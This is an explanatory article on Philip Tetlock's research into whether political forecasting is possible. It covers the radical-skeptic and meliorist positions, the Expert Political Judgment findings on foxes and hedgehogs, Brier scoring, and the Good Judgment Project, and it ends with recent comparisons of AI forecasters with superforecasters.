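# Radical skeptics and meliorists: Philip Tetlock's debate over whether forecasting is possible

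## What do radical skeptics and meliorists disagree about?

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied political forecasting since 1984. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked whether people who comment on politics and economics for a living can predict events better than well-informed laypeople, or better than a simple rule that extends current trends. In a study that lasted almost twenty years, 284 experts made 82,361 forecasts (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). Behind his question was an older one, whether anyone can forecast such events at all. Tetlock called the two sides of that debate radical skeptics and meliorists.

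A radical skeptic holds that political and economic events are so unpredictable that good forecasting records are due to luck. A meliorist (from the Latin for "better") holds that forecasting is fallible but that some people and methods are measurably better, and that people can improve. Both expect experts to get a great deal wrong, so examples of failed forecasts don't settle the debate. They disagree about whether some forecasters are consistently better than others. Meliorists assume that the present contains clues to the future and that some observers are better at spotting them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that radical skeptics counter every hypothesis of this kind with the null hypothesis. Skeptics predict no lasting differences in skill, whatever a forecaster's training,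 method or style of thought. Some forecasters will still rank above others in any given year, but skeptics expect that ranking not to predict the next year's.

Each side makes concessions. Skeptics grant that nobody needed expertise to know that war would not break out in Scandinavia in the 1990s. Meliorists grant that sudden shocks can defeat the best forecaster, and they expect some topics and periods to be far easier to predict than others. Tetlock (2012), in *How to Win at Forecasting*, called the best accuracy anyone could reach the "forecasting frontier". The frontier would be close to perfection if politics were as regular as a clock, and close to chance if politics were as unpredictable as a cloud, in which case even the most learned analyst would do about as well as random guessing. Radical skeptics believe the frontier is close to chance, while the meliorist position requires only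 that it be some way above chance.

### Is the world too unpredictable?

Tetlock's book gives the skeptics a full chapter. It separates ontological skeptics, who attribute forecasting failures to the nature of the world, from psychological skeptics, who attribute them to the human mind. *Why prediction is pointless* (Collins, 2016) reproduces long passages of the chapter. Collins largely sided with the skeptics before reading the book and partly still did afterwards.

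One ontological argument for radical skepticism is that history is path dependent, meaning that early accidents can determine later outcomes. A technology with a small early lead attracts more users because it already has users, and it can shut out a rival that would have served everyone better. To forecast the winner, an observer would have to identify the decisive accident while it still looked trivial. The economic historian Joel Mokyr made a similar point by comparing the search for the seeds of the Industrial Revolution to studying Jewish dissenters around the time of Christ.

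Meliorists answer that many systems have feedback that counteracts change. In the early 1980s, after a steep rise in oil prices, some industry observers predicted that the greatest triumphs of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, were already behind it. They reasoned that high prices would lead people to save fuel, drill new wells and turn to other sources of energy, which would bring the price back down. They were right, at least up to the time Tetlock wrote. Where such stabilizing feedback operates, predicting a long and radical departure from the status quo is usually a mistake, and a forecaster who knows that has an advantage. This reply applies better to oil prices than to a contest between two new technologies, where success makes further success more likely.

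Chaos supplies a more mathematical argument. In the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chaotic behavior looks random although it follows precise rules, and it is sensitive to the tiniest changes in starting conditions. The economist Deirdre McCloskey illustrated the idea with a textbook equation for a population of deer:

x(t+1) = β · x(t) · [1 − x(t)]

Here x(t) is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, and β sets how steeply the herd grows and crashes. More deer have more young, but they also exhaust the food and attract wolves, and the term in brackets represents this check on growth. McCloskey compared a β of 3.94 with a β of 3.935. The two herds stay almost identical for several years, then diverge sharply twenty-five years into the simulation. With β at 4, a small error doubles each year on average, so a biologist who halves the error in the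 deer count gains only one more year of useful forecasts.

Tetlock and Gardner (2015) give a political counterpart in *Superforecasting*. In December 2010, police in a Tunisian town humiliated a fruit seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, who then set himself on fire. Protests followed, the country's dictator fled within a month, and revolts spread across the Arab world. An observer could have said in any of the previous years that Tunisia was at risk of an uprising, but nobody could have predicted the day it would begin.

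McCloskey's equation also supports the meliorist reply. With β at 2.5, the herd settles at 60% of its maximum from any starting size, and lowering β by the same 0.005 reduces that only to 59.9%. Small causes have large effects in one part of the range and almost none in another, and the equation doesn't show which part elections or national borders fall in. Even a chaotic system can be predictable for a while. Tetlock and Gardner give the example of weather forecasts, which are typically quite accurate one or two days ahead but of little use much beyond a week. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, and only measurement can show where that limit is for a given subject.

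A third obstacle to forecasting is that opponents try to outguess each other. A footballer who always shot penalties to the left would soon stop scoring, so good players mix their shots, and the goalkeeper can't do much better than guess. Skeptics think that high-stakes politics often works this way and so resembles the stock market, where past movements are little help in predicting the next one. But this argument applies only when someone gains by being unpredictable, and nobody gains by making a country's average life span hard to predict. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues list life span, national income and borders among the slow-changing things that forecasters might have a reasonable chance of predicting.

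The skeptics' last ontological argument is that causes become visible only afterwards. Tetlock summarizes their view as "Retrodiction is enormously easier than prediction." Investigators of a 1979 airliner crash identified five contributing factors. But pilots are often tired, weather is often bad and radio messages are often unclear, and almost every such flight lands safely. A statistician who tried to predict crashes from the causes of past ones would fail badly. Skeptics expect models of wars, revolutions and currency crises to fail in the same way.

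Meliorists argue that forecasters can estimate the risk of an event even when they cannot predict the event itself. A structural engineer cannot predict the day a house will slide down a hill, but can estimate how the danger depends on the slope, the soil, the depth of the foundations and the severity of storms. Life insurers have profited from the same idea for well over a century. It is uncertain how far it applies to politics, since insurers have data on millions of similar lives and historians have only a few dozen comparable revolutions.

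### Are minds unfit for the task?

Psychological skeptics can accept that the world contains patterns and still doubt that people will find them. In laboratory studies, intelligent and motivated people with plenty of practice struggle to learn a rule that combines several cues, such as "the effect becomes more likely when one thing falls, another rises and a third stays in the middle". Politics is full of such combinations. People fall back on the nearest historical analogy instead, and fill the gaps in the record with whatever their ideology suggests would have happened.

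Skeptics also suspect that people want order, and that political belief systems exist less to predict events than to provide a "comforting illusion of predictability". Tetlock once watched a demonstration in which looking for order made people's guesses worse. A class of Yale undergraduates competed with a rat to guess which side of a T-shaped maze food would appear on. The side was random, with a 60% chance of left and 40% of right. The rat kept going left and was correct about 60% of the time. The students looked for a pattern and ended up choosing left on roughly 60% of trials and right on 40%. That strategy succeeds 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, which is about what they scored.

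The rat had in effect used a base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind happens in a comparable set of cases. If incumbents win 80% of elections and a forecaster knows little else, the best guess is that the incumbent will win. People tend to neglect base rates when they have a good story. For example, a vivid account of how a government might collapse can influence them more than the fact that few governments have collapsed in similar circumstances.

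This is evidence against human forecasters as they usually work, but it supports radical skepticism less well than it seems to. The food was placed at random, yet some ways of predicting its location were still better than others. Better methods should raise accuracy if the problem lies in forecasters' minds, but no method should if it lies in the world. Tetlock and Gardner cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed twenty studies in 1954 and found that simple formulas predicted outcomes such as college success and return to prison more accurately than experts did. More than two hundred later studies have mostly confirmed this. Tetlock and Gardner admit that formulas with such a record rarely exist for political questions, so the finding shows that judgment can be improved upon, but not how to do so when forecasting a civil war.

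Whether people can learn to forecast better probably depends on feedback. Poker players get quick, clear results and draw from a known deck. Tetlock argued in 2012 that forecasters who work from election polls are in a similar position, but those who forecast civil wars are not. He treated how closely world politics resembles poker as an open, empirical question.

### The argument from luck

Suppose 1,024 people each call ten tosses of a fair coin. The chance of calling all ten correctly is one in 1,024, so on average one person will have a perfect record. About 56 people should get at least eight right. An observer who looked only at the top 2%, about twenty people, would see that they had all called at least eight correctly, and might well look for an explanation.

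Radical skeptics attribute the success of celebrated forecasters to luck. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project gave the name "superforecasters" to roughly the best 2% of its volunteers in a given year. *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) points out that 2% of forecasters were bound to be in the top 2%. Luck can also produce differences between groups. If researchers compare specialists with generalists on enough topics, the specialists will win some of the comparisons by chance, as *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges about its own results.

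Another round of forecasts helps separate skill from luck. The winner of a coin-calling contest should call about five of the next ten tosses correctly, like everybody else. A top forecaster with real skill should stay above average, though probably by less than before, because the best score in any large group usually reflects both skill and luck. Meliorists therefore expect top forecasters to fall only part of the way back to the average, while radical skeptics expect them to fall all the way. The new round also has to cover different conditions, because a habitual pessimist may get twenty questions right in one recession, which is closer to one lucky call than to twenty independent successes.

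### Scoring a forecast

None of this works unless forecasters commit to clear predictions. Commentators tend to write that a tax rise "could" cause a recession, and readers may take "could" to mean anything from one chance in ten million to 70%, depending on the context. Forecasters can also back away from their claims after the event. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that forecasters who at first thought they were good sounded like radical skeptics by the end.

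Tetlock therefore asked for numbers on questions with checkable answers. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes a typical case in which an expert rated three outcomes from 0 to 10, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. A good question should pass what Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words meant. Researchers can then judge the answers by two standards, which *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) calls coherence and correspondence. Coherent judgments obey the rules of probability, so the chances of three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to 100%. Correspondent judgments agree with what happened, and the argument about luck concerns this second standard.

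The usual measure of correspondence is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared gap between the probabilities given and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who says 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Because the gap is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. Some studies use this scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Others add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second, so readers need to check which scale each study uses before comparing scores.

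The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination, also called resolution, is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Uncertainty is a property of the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them. It equals the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate.

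Suppose three forecasters, Ann, Ben and Carl, predict ten possible events, of which three happen, so that uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Ann says 30% for every event. Ben says 60% for five events, three of which happen, and 0% for the other five, none of which happens. Carl sorts the events into the same two groups as Ben but overconfidently says 90% for the first group and 10% for the second.

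| Forecaster | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Carl | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ann has only reported the base rate, while Ben has separated likely events from unlikely ones. Carl knows as much as Ben, but overconfidence makes his forecasts less accurate. A radical skeptic can accept Ann's result, since anyone who looked up the base rate could match it. Ben's result would be evidence against radical skepticism if he could repeat it on new questions.

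Some studies report discrimination on its own, as the "area under the curve" (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect sorting earns 1. Ann's AUC is 0.5, and Ben and Carl both have 0.86.

Scores mean little without a comparison. If only one event in a hundred happens, a person who says 1% every time earns a Brier score of about 0.01 without any insight. A forecasting tournament provides a comparison because many people give probabilities for the same checkable events and organizers score them on the outcomes. Organizers can also enter a random guesser, a base rate and a trend extrapolation, which predicts that a quantity will keep changing as it has been. An expert who beats the random guesser but loses to the trend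 extrapolation has shown little that someone couldn't get by extending a line on a graph.

The choice of questions can still favor one side. The skeptics would win easily if forecasters were asked who will be president of the United States in 25 years, as would the meliorists if the question were whether Norway will build nuclear weapons. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), complained that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find dumb, which excluded the matters on which experts agree and are most likely to be right. The political scientist Daniel Treisman has suggested that expertise should show on subjects regular enough for knowledge to help, but not so regular that outsiders see the answer too. If he is right, each camp could win fairly on different subjects, and an average over all questions would hide this.

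### Tetlock's own position

Tetlock's position is between the two camps and has shifted a little over time. While recruiting volunteers for the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers launched in 2011, he called himself a moderate skeptic. He allowed that some people might beat chance and simple rules over long periods, but he thought they would be hard to identify in advance and guessed that the room for improvement was often fairly small. By December 2012, some of the volunteers were making far more accurate forecasts than he had thought possible.

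In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock called himself an "optimistic skeptic". He was skeptical because of the butterfly effect, in which small events can have large, unpredictable consequences, as when a Tunisian fruit seller's self-immolation helped set off the Arab Spring. He therefore thought it misguided to believe that anyone could see very far ahead. He was optimistic partly because weather forecasters improve by making forecasts, measuring their accuracy and revising, and hardly anyone in politics had tried this. Nobody knew how good political forecasts could become.

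Tetlock has also objected to how others use his work. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, the interviewer asked him about people who had cited his 2005 book as grounds for ignoring expert opinion on Brexit, among them the comedian John Cleese and the politician Michael Gove. Tetlock called that "a somewhat dangerous misreading". He said it was dangerous to ignore the experts completely, though he did not claim they would prove right.

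## What did Tetlock's twenty-year study of experts find?

The 284 experts included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Tetlock reports that they typically had a doctorate and had worked in their field for twelve years on average, and that he had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part. According to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a grantmaker's review of past forecasts, each expert made predictions about four nations, two inside their field and two outside it, on about seventeen subjects per nation. A typical question was whether a country's defense spending, as a share of government spending, would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next five years. Other questions concerned elections, coups, inflation and borders, and special exercises covered the 1991 Gulf War, the adoption of the euro and whether technology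 shares were in a bubble.

Accounts of the study give different totals because the experts gave three probabilities for most questions, one for each possible answer. The total of 82,361 counts every probability, while Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report some 28,000 predictions. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,500, and the few questions with only two possible answers may explain the difference.

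Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with several benchmarks. The crudest was random guessing, nicknamed the dart-throwing chimp, which gives each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance. He also used base rates, trend extrapolations and formal statistical models. Experts answering outside their own field served as well-informed non-experts, and a group of Berkeley undergraduates represented the general public.

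### How experts compared with simple rules

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists the scores from the book and distinguishes two thinking styles that Tetlock found among the experts. Foxes combine many ideas and doubt themselves, while hedgehogs apply one big idea with confidence.

| Method | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Formal statistical models | 0.07 |
| Cautious trend extrapolation | 0.035 |
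| Aggressive trend extrapolation | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0.00 |
| Base rates for the whole period, including the future | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past (two versions) | −0.025 and −0.045 |

The scale appears to be discrimination minus calibration error, because subtracting the experts' calibration error from their discrimination score gives almost exactly zero. On such a scale, a forecaster who knew in advance how often each kind of outcome would occur, and gave those same frequencies as the probabilities in every forecast, would score zero.

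Much of the table supports the radical skeptics. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and worse than either kind of trend extrapolation. The formal models, which predict a quantity from its own recent values and those of related quantities, did better than everyone. They explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. But simply projecting the base rates of the recent past would have done worse than random guessing.

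The experts were also overconfident. According to a review of Tetlock and Gardner's book, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not happen. They also expected too much change, and Tetlock found that this error was larger when they forecast in their own field.

The experts' backgrounds did little to identify the good forecasters. Education, years of experience, academic employment and access to classified information had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy. More famous experts were slightly less accurate, but this relationship wasn't significant either. Experts were about as accurate outside their field as inside it. Gardner and Tetlock concluded that knowledge beyond roughly the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist* adds little to accuracy. Radical skeptics would have predicted most of these results.

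### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock took the names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had taken them from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." Hedgehogs in the study applied one analytical tool to many areas and often called outcomes certain or impossible. When they explained a forecast, they were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". Foxes drew on many sources, often said "maybe", and changed direction mid-argument with words like "although" and "but".

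Foxes beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' forecasts explained less than 7%. How the experts thought mattered more than what they believed. Neither left-wing nor right-wing experts had a significant advantage. Extreme views made little difference to foxes' performance, but hedgehogs with extreme views did far worse than moderate hedgehogs.

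Hedgehogs did worse inside their own field than outside it, whereas foxes did better inside theirs. One explanation is that hedgehogs who know more can find more ways to defend a favorite theory. Tetlock's findings on how experts changed their minds fit this explanation. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, can be used to calculate how much people should revise a belief after an outcome, based on the odds they had accepted beforehand. When their forecasts failed, foxes made 59% of the prescribed revision and hedgehogs made 19%. If an expert's confidence in a theory should have fallen from 80% to 50%, a typical fox's would have fallen to about 62% and a typical hedgehog's to about 74%. After successful forecasts, foxes made 60% of the prescribed revision, about the same as after failures, while hedgehogs made 80%.

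When their predictions failed, many experts said that the outcome had almost happened, would still happen, or had been prevented by an unforeseeable shock. Tetlock tested whether allowing for such excuses would raise the hedgehogs' scores to the foxes' level. He gave extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, and gave partial credit for near misses. The hedgehogs caught up only when he made implausibly large allowances for near misses.

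Open-mindedness also had a drawback. Tetlock asked some experts to imagine in detail several ways events might unfold, an exercise consultants recommend to counter narrow thinking. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their accuracy stayed the same. Foxes took the scenarios seriously and became less accurate. Imagining each scenario made it seem more likely, so they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%.

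Radical skeptics expect no style of thinking to give a lasting advantage, so the gap between foxes and hedgehogs counts against their view. Tetlock examined many characteristics, and one of them could have correlated with accuracy by chance. But the result was significant at the 1% level, meaning that a relationship this strong would appear less than 1% of the time if thinking style made no difference. The foxes' advantage also held for short-term and long-term forecasts. And people who did well on short-term questions tended to do well on long-term ones and on subjects outside their field, which would not happen if they had merely been lucky.

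The null hypothesis is that forecasters don't differ in skill, so this evidence counts against it even though the foxes were less accurate than the models. The models' success is a problem for skeptics who think the world is too unpredictable to forecast, since no equation could explain 47% of the variation in events that were close to random. Skeptics who blame the limits of the human mind can welcome that success, but they still have to explain why foxes forecast better than hedgehogs. They could reply that foxes were more accurate partly because they expected less change, which a forecaster can do without understanding any particular country. Even so, expecting less change is a measurable difference between forecasters that improves forecasts.

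### Were the experts no better than chimps?

The study became famous for the joke that the average expert was roughly as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee. Tetlock had used the metaphor himself and didn't mind the joke at first, but he tired of it as people began to cite his research as proof that all expert forecasts are useless. Tetlock and Gardner point out that the average expert did little better than guessing on "many" of the questions, not all. Experts beat chance most easily when forecasting one year ahead, and their accuracy fell toward chance at three to five years.

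Tetlock and colleagues give a more favorable account in their later paper on long-range forecasts. They write that the study did not show that experts were no better than chimps. They also write that it did not show "the futility of forecasting beyond 3 or 5 years," because it had no data that directly addressed that question.

The book's own scores help to reconcile these statements. Open Philanthropy reproduces them, with "short-term" meaning one or two years and "long-term" usually three to five:

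| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 0.021 |

By Tetlock's conversion, a discrimination score of 0.01 means that forecasters predicted about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Experts therefore predicted about 16% of it in the short term and 13% in the long term. Random guessing would predict none, so their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones declined only a little. Overconfidence brought their overall accuracy closer to that of random guessing. Subtracting calibration error from discrimination gives experts 0.004 in the short term and −0.005 in the long term, compared with about −0.01 for random guessing over all questions. By this rough calculation, experts' lead over random guessing shrank by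 more than half between the short and long term but did not disappear.

The study showed that the average expert's accuracy fell toward chance, but not that it reached chance. The average also combines hedgehogs, who did worse than chance, with foxes, who did better. Some of the long-term decline may be due to hedgehogs, who were especially weak on long-term questions in their own field. The book could show very little about longer periods, because only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by the time Tetlock wrote it, and none of the 25-year ones had. Tetlock and Gardner's remark that there is "no evidence" that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious, therefore mostly reflects how little anyone had tested such forecasts.

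### Did Tetlock test the right things?

In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (2007), Bryan Caplan argues that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts, because he left out the ones they find dumb, and too easy for chimps, meaning random guessers. Tetlock had divided the possible answers into reasonable ranges, so a random guess could never be absurd. If he had simply asked for next year's inflation rate, a random guesser might have said 400%, and no economist would have. Caplan also stresses that the undergraduates did far worse than the experts and even worse than the chimp. The study therefore doesn't support trusting the public over experts.

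Tetlock has accepted much of this, as his objections to the chimp joke show. Caplan's criticism limits the poor results to questions on which experts disagree. But easier questions would have raised nearly everyone's scores, so the criticism doesn't affect the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, who faced the same kinds of questions.

In 2010 the journal *Critical Review* held a symposium on the book. In his contribution, *Judging Judgment*, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argued that Tetlock had chosen people for their knowledge of facts and so had tested their personal judgment, not the best methods of forecasting. His own method uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Experts supply only the facts: who wants to influence a decision, what each person wants, how much each cares, how flexible each is and how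 much power each has. A model then calculates how the bargaining will end. He says the CIA and others credit such methods with about 90% accuracy.

Tetlock had doubted that real people behave as game theory assumes. He cited a *Financial Times* contest to guess a number from 0 to 100, won by whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average guess. If the others guess at random, the average is 50 and the best answer is about 33. If everyone reasons that far, the best answer is about 22, and repeating the argument leads to zero. The readers' answer was around 18. Bueno de Mesquita replied that readers wanted to win the prize, a trip on Concorde, rather than give the textbook solution, and that a clever reader who expected many ties at zero might guess a little higher. He also pointed to hundreds of published predictions, most of them in print before anyone knew the outcome. His record against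 other models is good but mixed. His model won a 1994 comparison on European Union decisions, several rivals did better in a larger one in 2006, and his newer model then beat those rivals on the same data.

In a 2011 exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Bueno de Mesquita had not given a wide range of foxes the chance to match him. Bueno de Mesquita answered that he had made his software freely available to researchers, and that in 2003 his method had won a US defense agency's contest to predict al Qaeda's tactics and targets. In *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net*, Hanson replied that the contest had compared about six quantitative approaches, most likely all hedgehogs. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, Gardner and Tetlock asked for a neutral organizer and a harder comparison. A model that beats 80% of the experts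 who supply its facts may still lose to the average of their forecasts, because such averages often beat 80% of the individuals too. The published comparisons show that Bueno de Mesquita's model can compete with other models, but they don't show whether it adds anything to a simple average of expert opinion.

### Do hedgehogs have other uses?

The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in the same exchange. He replied to Gardner and Tetlock that economists mostly study what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy, whereas Tetlock had asked simply what would happen. He thought a few firm principles were better for studying policies than a mixture of perspectives. His example was Milton Friedman, who correctly predicted from simple theory in 1968 that continued inflation would not reduce unemployment and would instead lead to stagnation alongside inflation.

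Gardner and Tetlock called this hypothesis worth testing but doubted it. A government rarely adopts exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, so the forecaster can always say the condition was not met. They also knew of no evidence that experts predict policy changes better than they predict the results. Hanson suggested scoring only the forecasts whose conditions came true, but this would take many more forecasts than Tetlock's already enormous study. One successful prediction by Friedman can't settle the matter, because the book's critics and defenders could both find hedgehogs who were right and others who were wrong.

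Gardner and Tetlock found another defense of hedgehogs more plausible. When something really surprising happens, a hedgehog has usually predicted it. But hedgehogs also raise many false alarms, and whether their occasional successes justify these depends on how much harm a missed disaster would do.

Tschoegl and Armstrong turn this into practical advice. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, and noticed that his clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the likeliest one. He suggests that they talk to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then calculate the average and the spread. If the foxes all expect growth of 2% and the hedgehogs expect 5% and −1%, the average is still 2%, but the client also knows to prepare for higher or lower growth. In Tetlock's data, the average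 hedgehog forecast differed little from the average fox forecast, so including both kinds of hedgehog should introduce little bias. The hedgehogs' low scores don't refute this defense, because it requires clients to hear from hedgehogs on both sides, not any one hedgehog to be accurate. A client who listens only to the pessimist will get a worse forecast than any of the foxes would have given.

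## Have later tournaments shown lasting skill, and how far ahead does it reach?

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), funded a forecasting contest. Unlike Tetlock's first study, it had public winners and losers. Five research teams forecast the same events, and the Good Judgment Project won. IARPA also compared the teams with a control group. It asked more than 400 questions, on subjects such as oil prices, changes of leader and clashes in the East China Sea. Most concerned events between a month and a year away.

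### How the Good Judgment Project won

The project recruited thousands of volunteers online and pooled their answers. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, which appears to mean that its Brier score was lower by those percentages.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) traces the lead to four sources. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters added about 10%, and training added another 10%. Volunteers gained a further 10% by working in teams or in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Better methods of pooling forecasts added 35% compared with a simple average. These figures don't add up to the total lead because each has its own comparison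 group.

The project pooled forecasts by averaging them and then pushing the average towards 0 or 1. Suppose five people hold different pieces of evidence, and each concludes that an event is 70% likely. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all five pieces would be more confident than that. One way to adjust the average is to turn it into odds and raise them to a power. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. If all five people had based their forecasts on the same newspaper article, this adjustment would make the pooled forecast overconfident.

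Training provides the cleanest test of radical skepticism because the project assigned it at random. The material took about an hour to read and covered base rates, averaging several estimates, statistical models and common biases. Trained volunteers were about 10% more accurate, and the benefit appeared in all four years. Luck and prior talent are poor explanations for a difference between large random groups. Training may have worked partly by making people try harder, since trained volunteers made more forecasts per question, but Kokotajlo reports that it also seemed to improve accuracy directly. Of the taught principles that volunteers reported using, only comparison with similar past cases was associated with significantly better forecasts.

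### Were the superforecasters lucky?

Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, in elite teams. About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected if rankings were pure luck. Some experts the project consulted had thought the superforecasters were merely lucky and would fall back to the average. Among all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at about 0.65 with accuracy in the next, so those who beat the average typically kept about two-thirds of their lead, as meliorists would expect.

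Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2014 that superforecasters as a group did not fall back at all. This is harder to interpret because they worked in elite teams. Teamwork also improved accuracy among ordinary volunteers, so it could have hidden a decline in the superforecasters' individual performance. Being called superforecasters may also have made them work harder. In 2014 the researchers had not yet tested how superforecasters would do without the label, or how ordinary volunteers would do with it. The project's results therefore don't show how much of the superforecasters' lasting advantage came from their own talent. This uncertainty doesn't support radical skepticism, though, because a team structure that reliably improves forecasts is evidence that forecasting methods can work.

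*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows mathematically why a single year's ranking is weak evidence of skill. It compares a perfect forecaster with a rival whose probabilities are ten percentage points off. If every event has a true probability of 50%, the perfect forecaster says 50% each time and always scores 0.25. The rival says 60% or 40%, and scores 0.16 when the error happens to be towards the outcome and 0.36 when it is away from it. The rival's average is 0.26, only 0.01 worse than the perfect forecaster's, while luck moves the rival's score on each question by 0.10 in either direction.

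The effect of luck on an average score shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of questions. After 100 questions, its typical effect on the rival's average is 0.10/√100 = 0.01, as large as the penalty for the error, so the rival beats the perfect forecaster about 16% of the time. After 400 questions, the effect of luck is half as large, and the rival wins about 2% of the time. MacKay won his own department's tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 points. His rule of thumb is that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only with a lead of more than 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

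A large field makes the problem worse. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate contestant, and the most accurate one never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score. Weaker contestants' forecasts were more scattered, and a few scored better because they happened to err toward the actual outcomes. This effect faded when even the best contestants made sizable errors. Aldous assumed that contestants err independently, but real forecasters read the same news and often make the same mistakes.

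He suggested that his results cast some doubt on picking out top performers each year. IARPA asked roughly 100 questions a year, so some of each year's superforecasters were probably lucky. But if luck had produced most of the top 2%, nearly all would have lost their places the following year. Instead, 70% kept them, and it's hard to believe that working in elite teams was the only reason.

### Did volunteers beat intelligence analysts?

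The project's best-known claim is that its volunteers beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. Kokotajlo quotes a statement in which the project put its lead over a prediction market inside the intelligence community at 25% or 30%. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers repeat the claim that the volunteers beat the analysts and cite a 2016 comparison by Goldstein and colleagues.

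The same statement adds that superforecasters beat the project's own prediction market by about the same margin, so the analysts' market seems to have been about as accurate as the volunteers' market. The superforecasters beat the analysts through a combination of selection, teamwork and pooling, and the analysts' market did not have all of these advantages. A fairer test would pick the best analysts, put them in teams and pool their forecasts in the same way. The comparison supports the project's methods, but it doesn't show that amateurs have better judgment than professionals. It also suggests that secret information gave the analysts little advantage on these questions, which agrees with Tetlock's earlier finding that experts with access to it were not significantly more accurate.

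### How AI forecasters compare

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters at predicting future events. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms.

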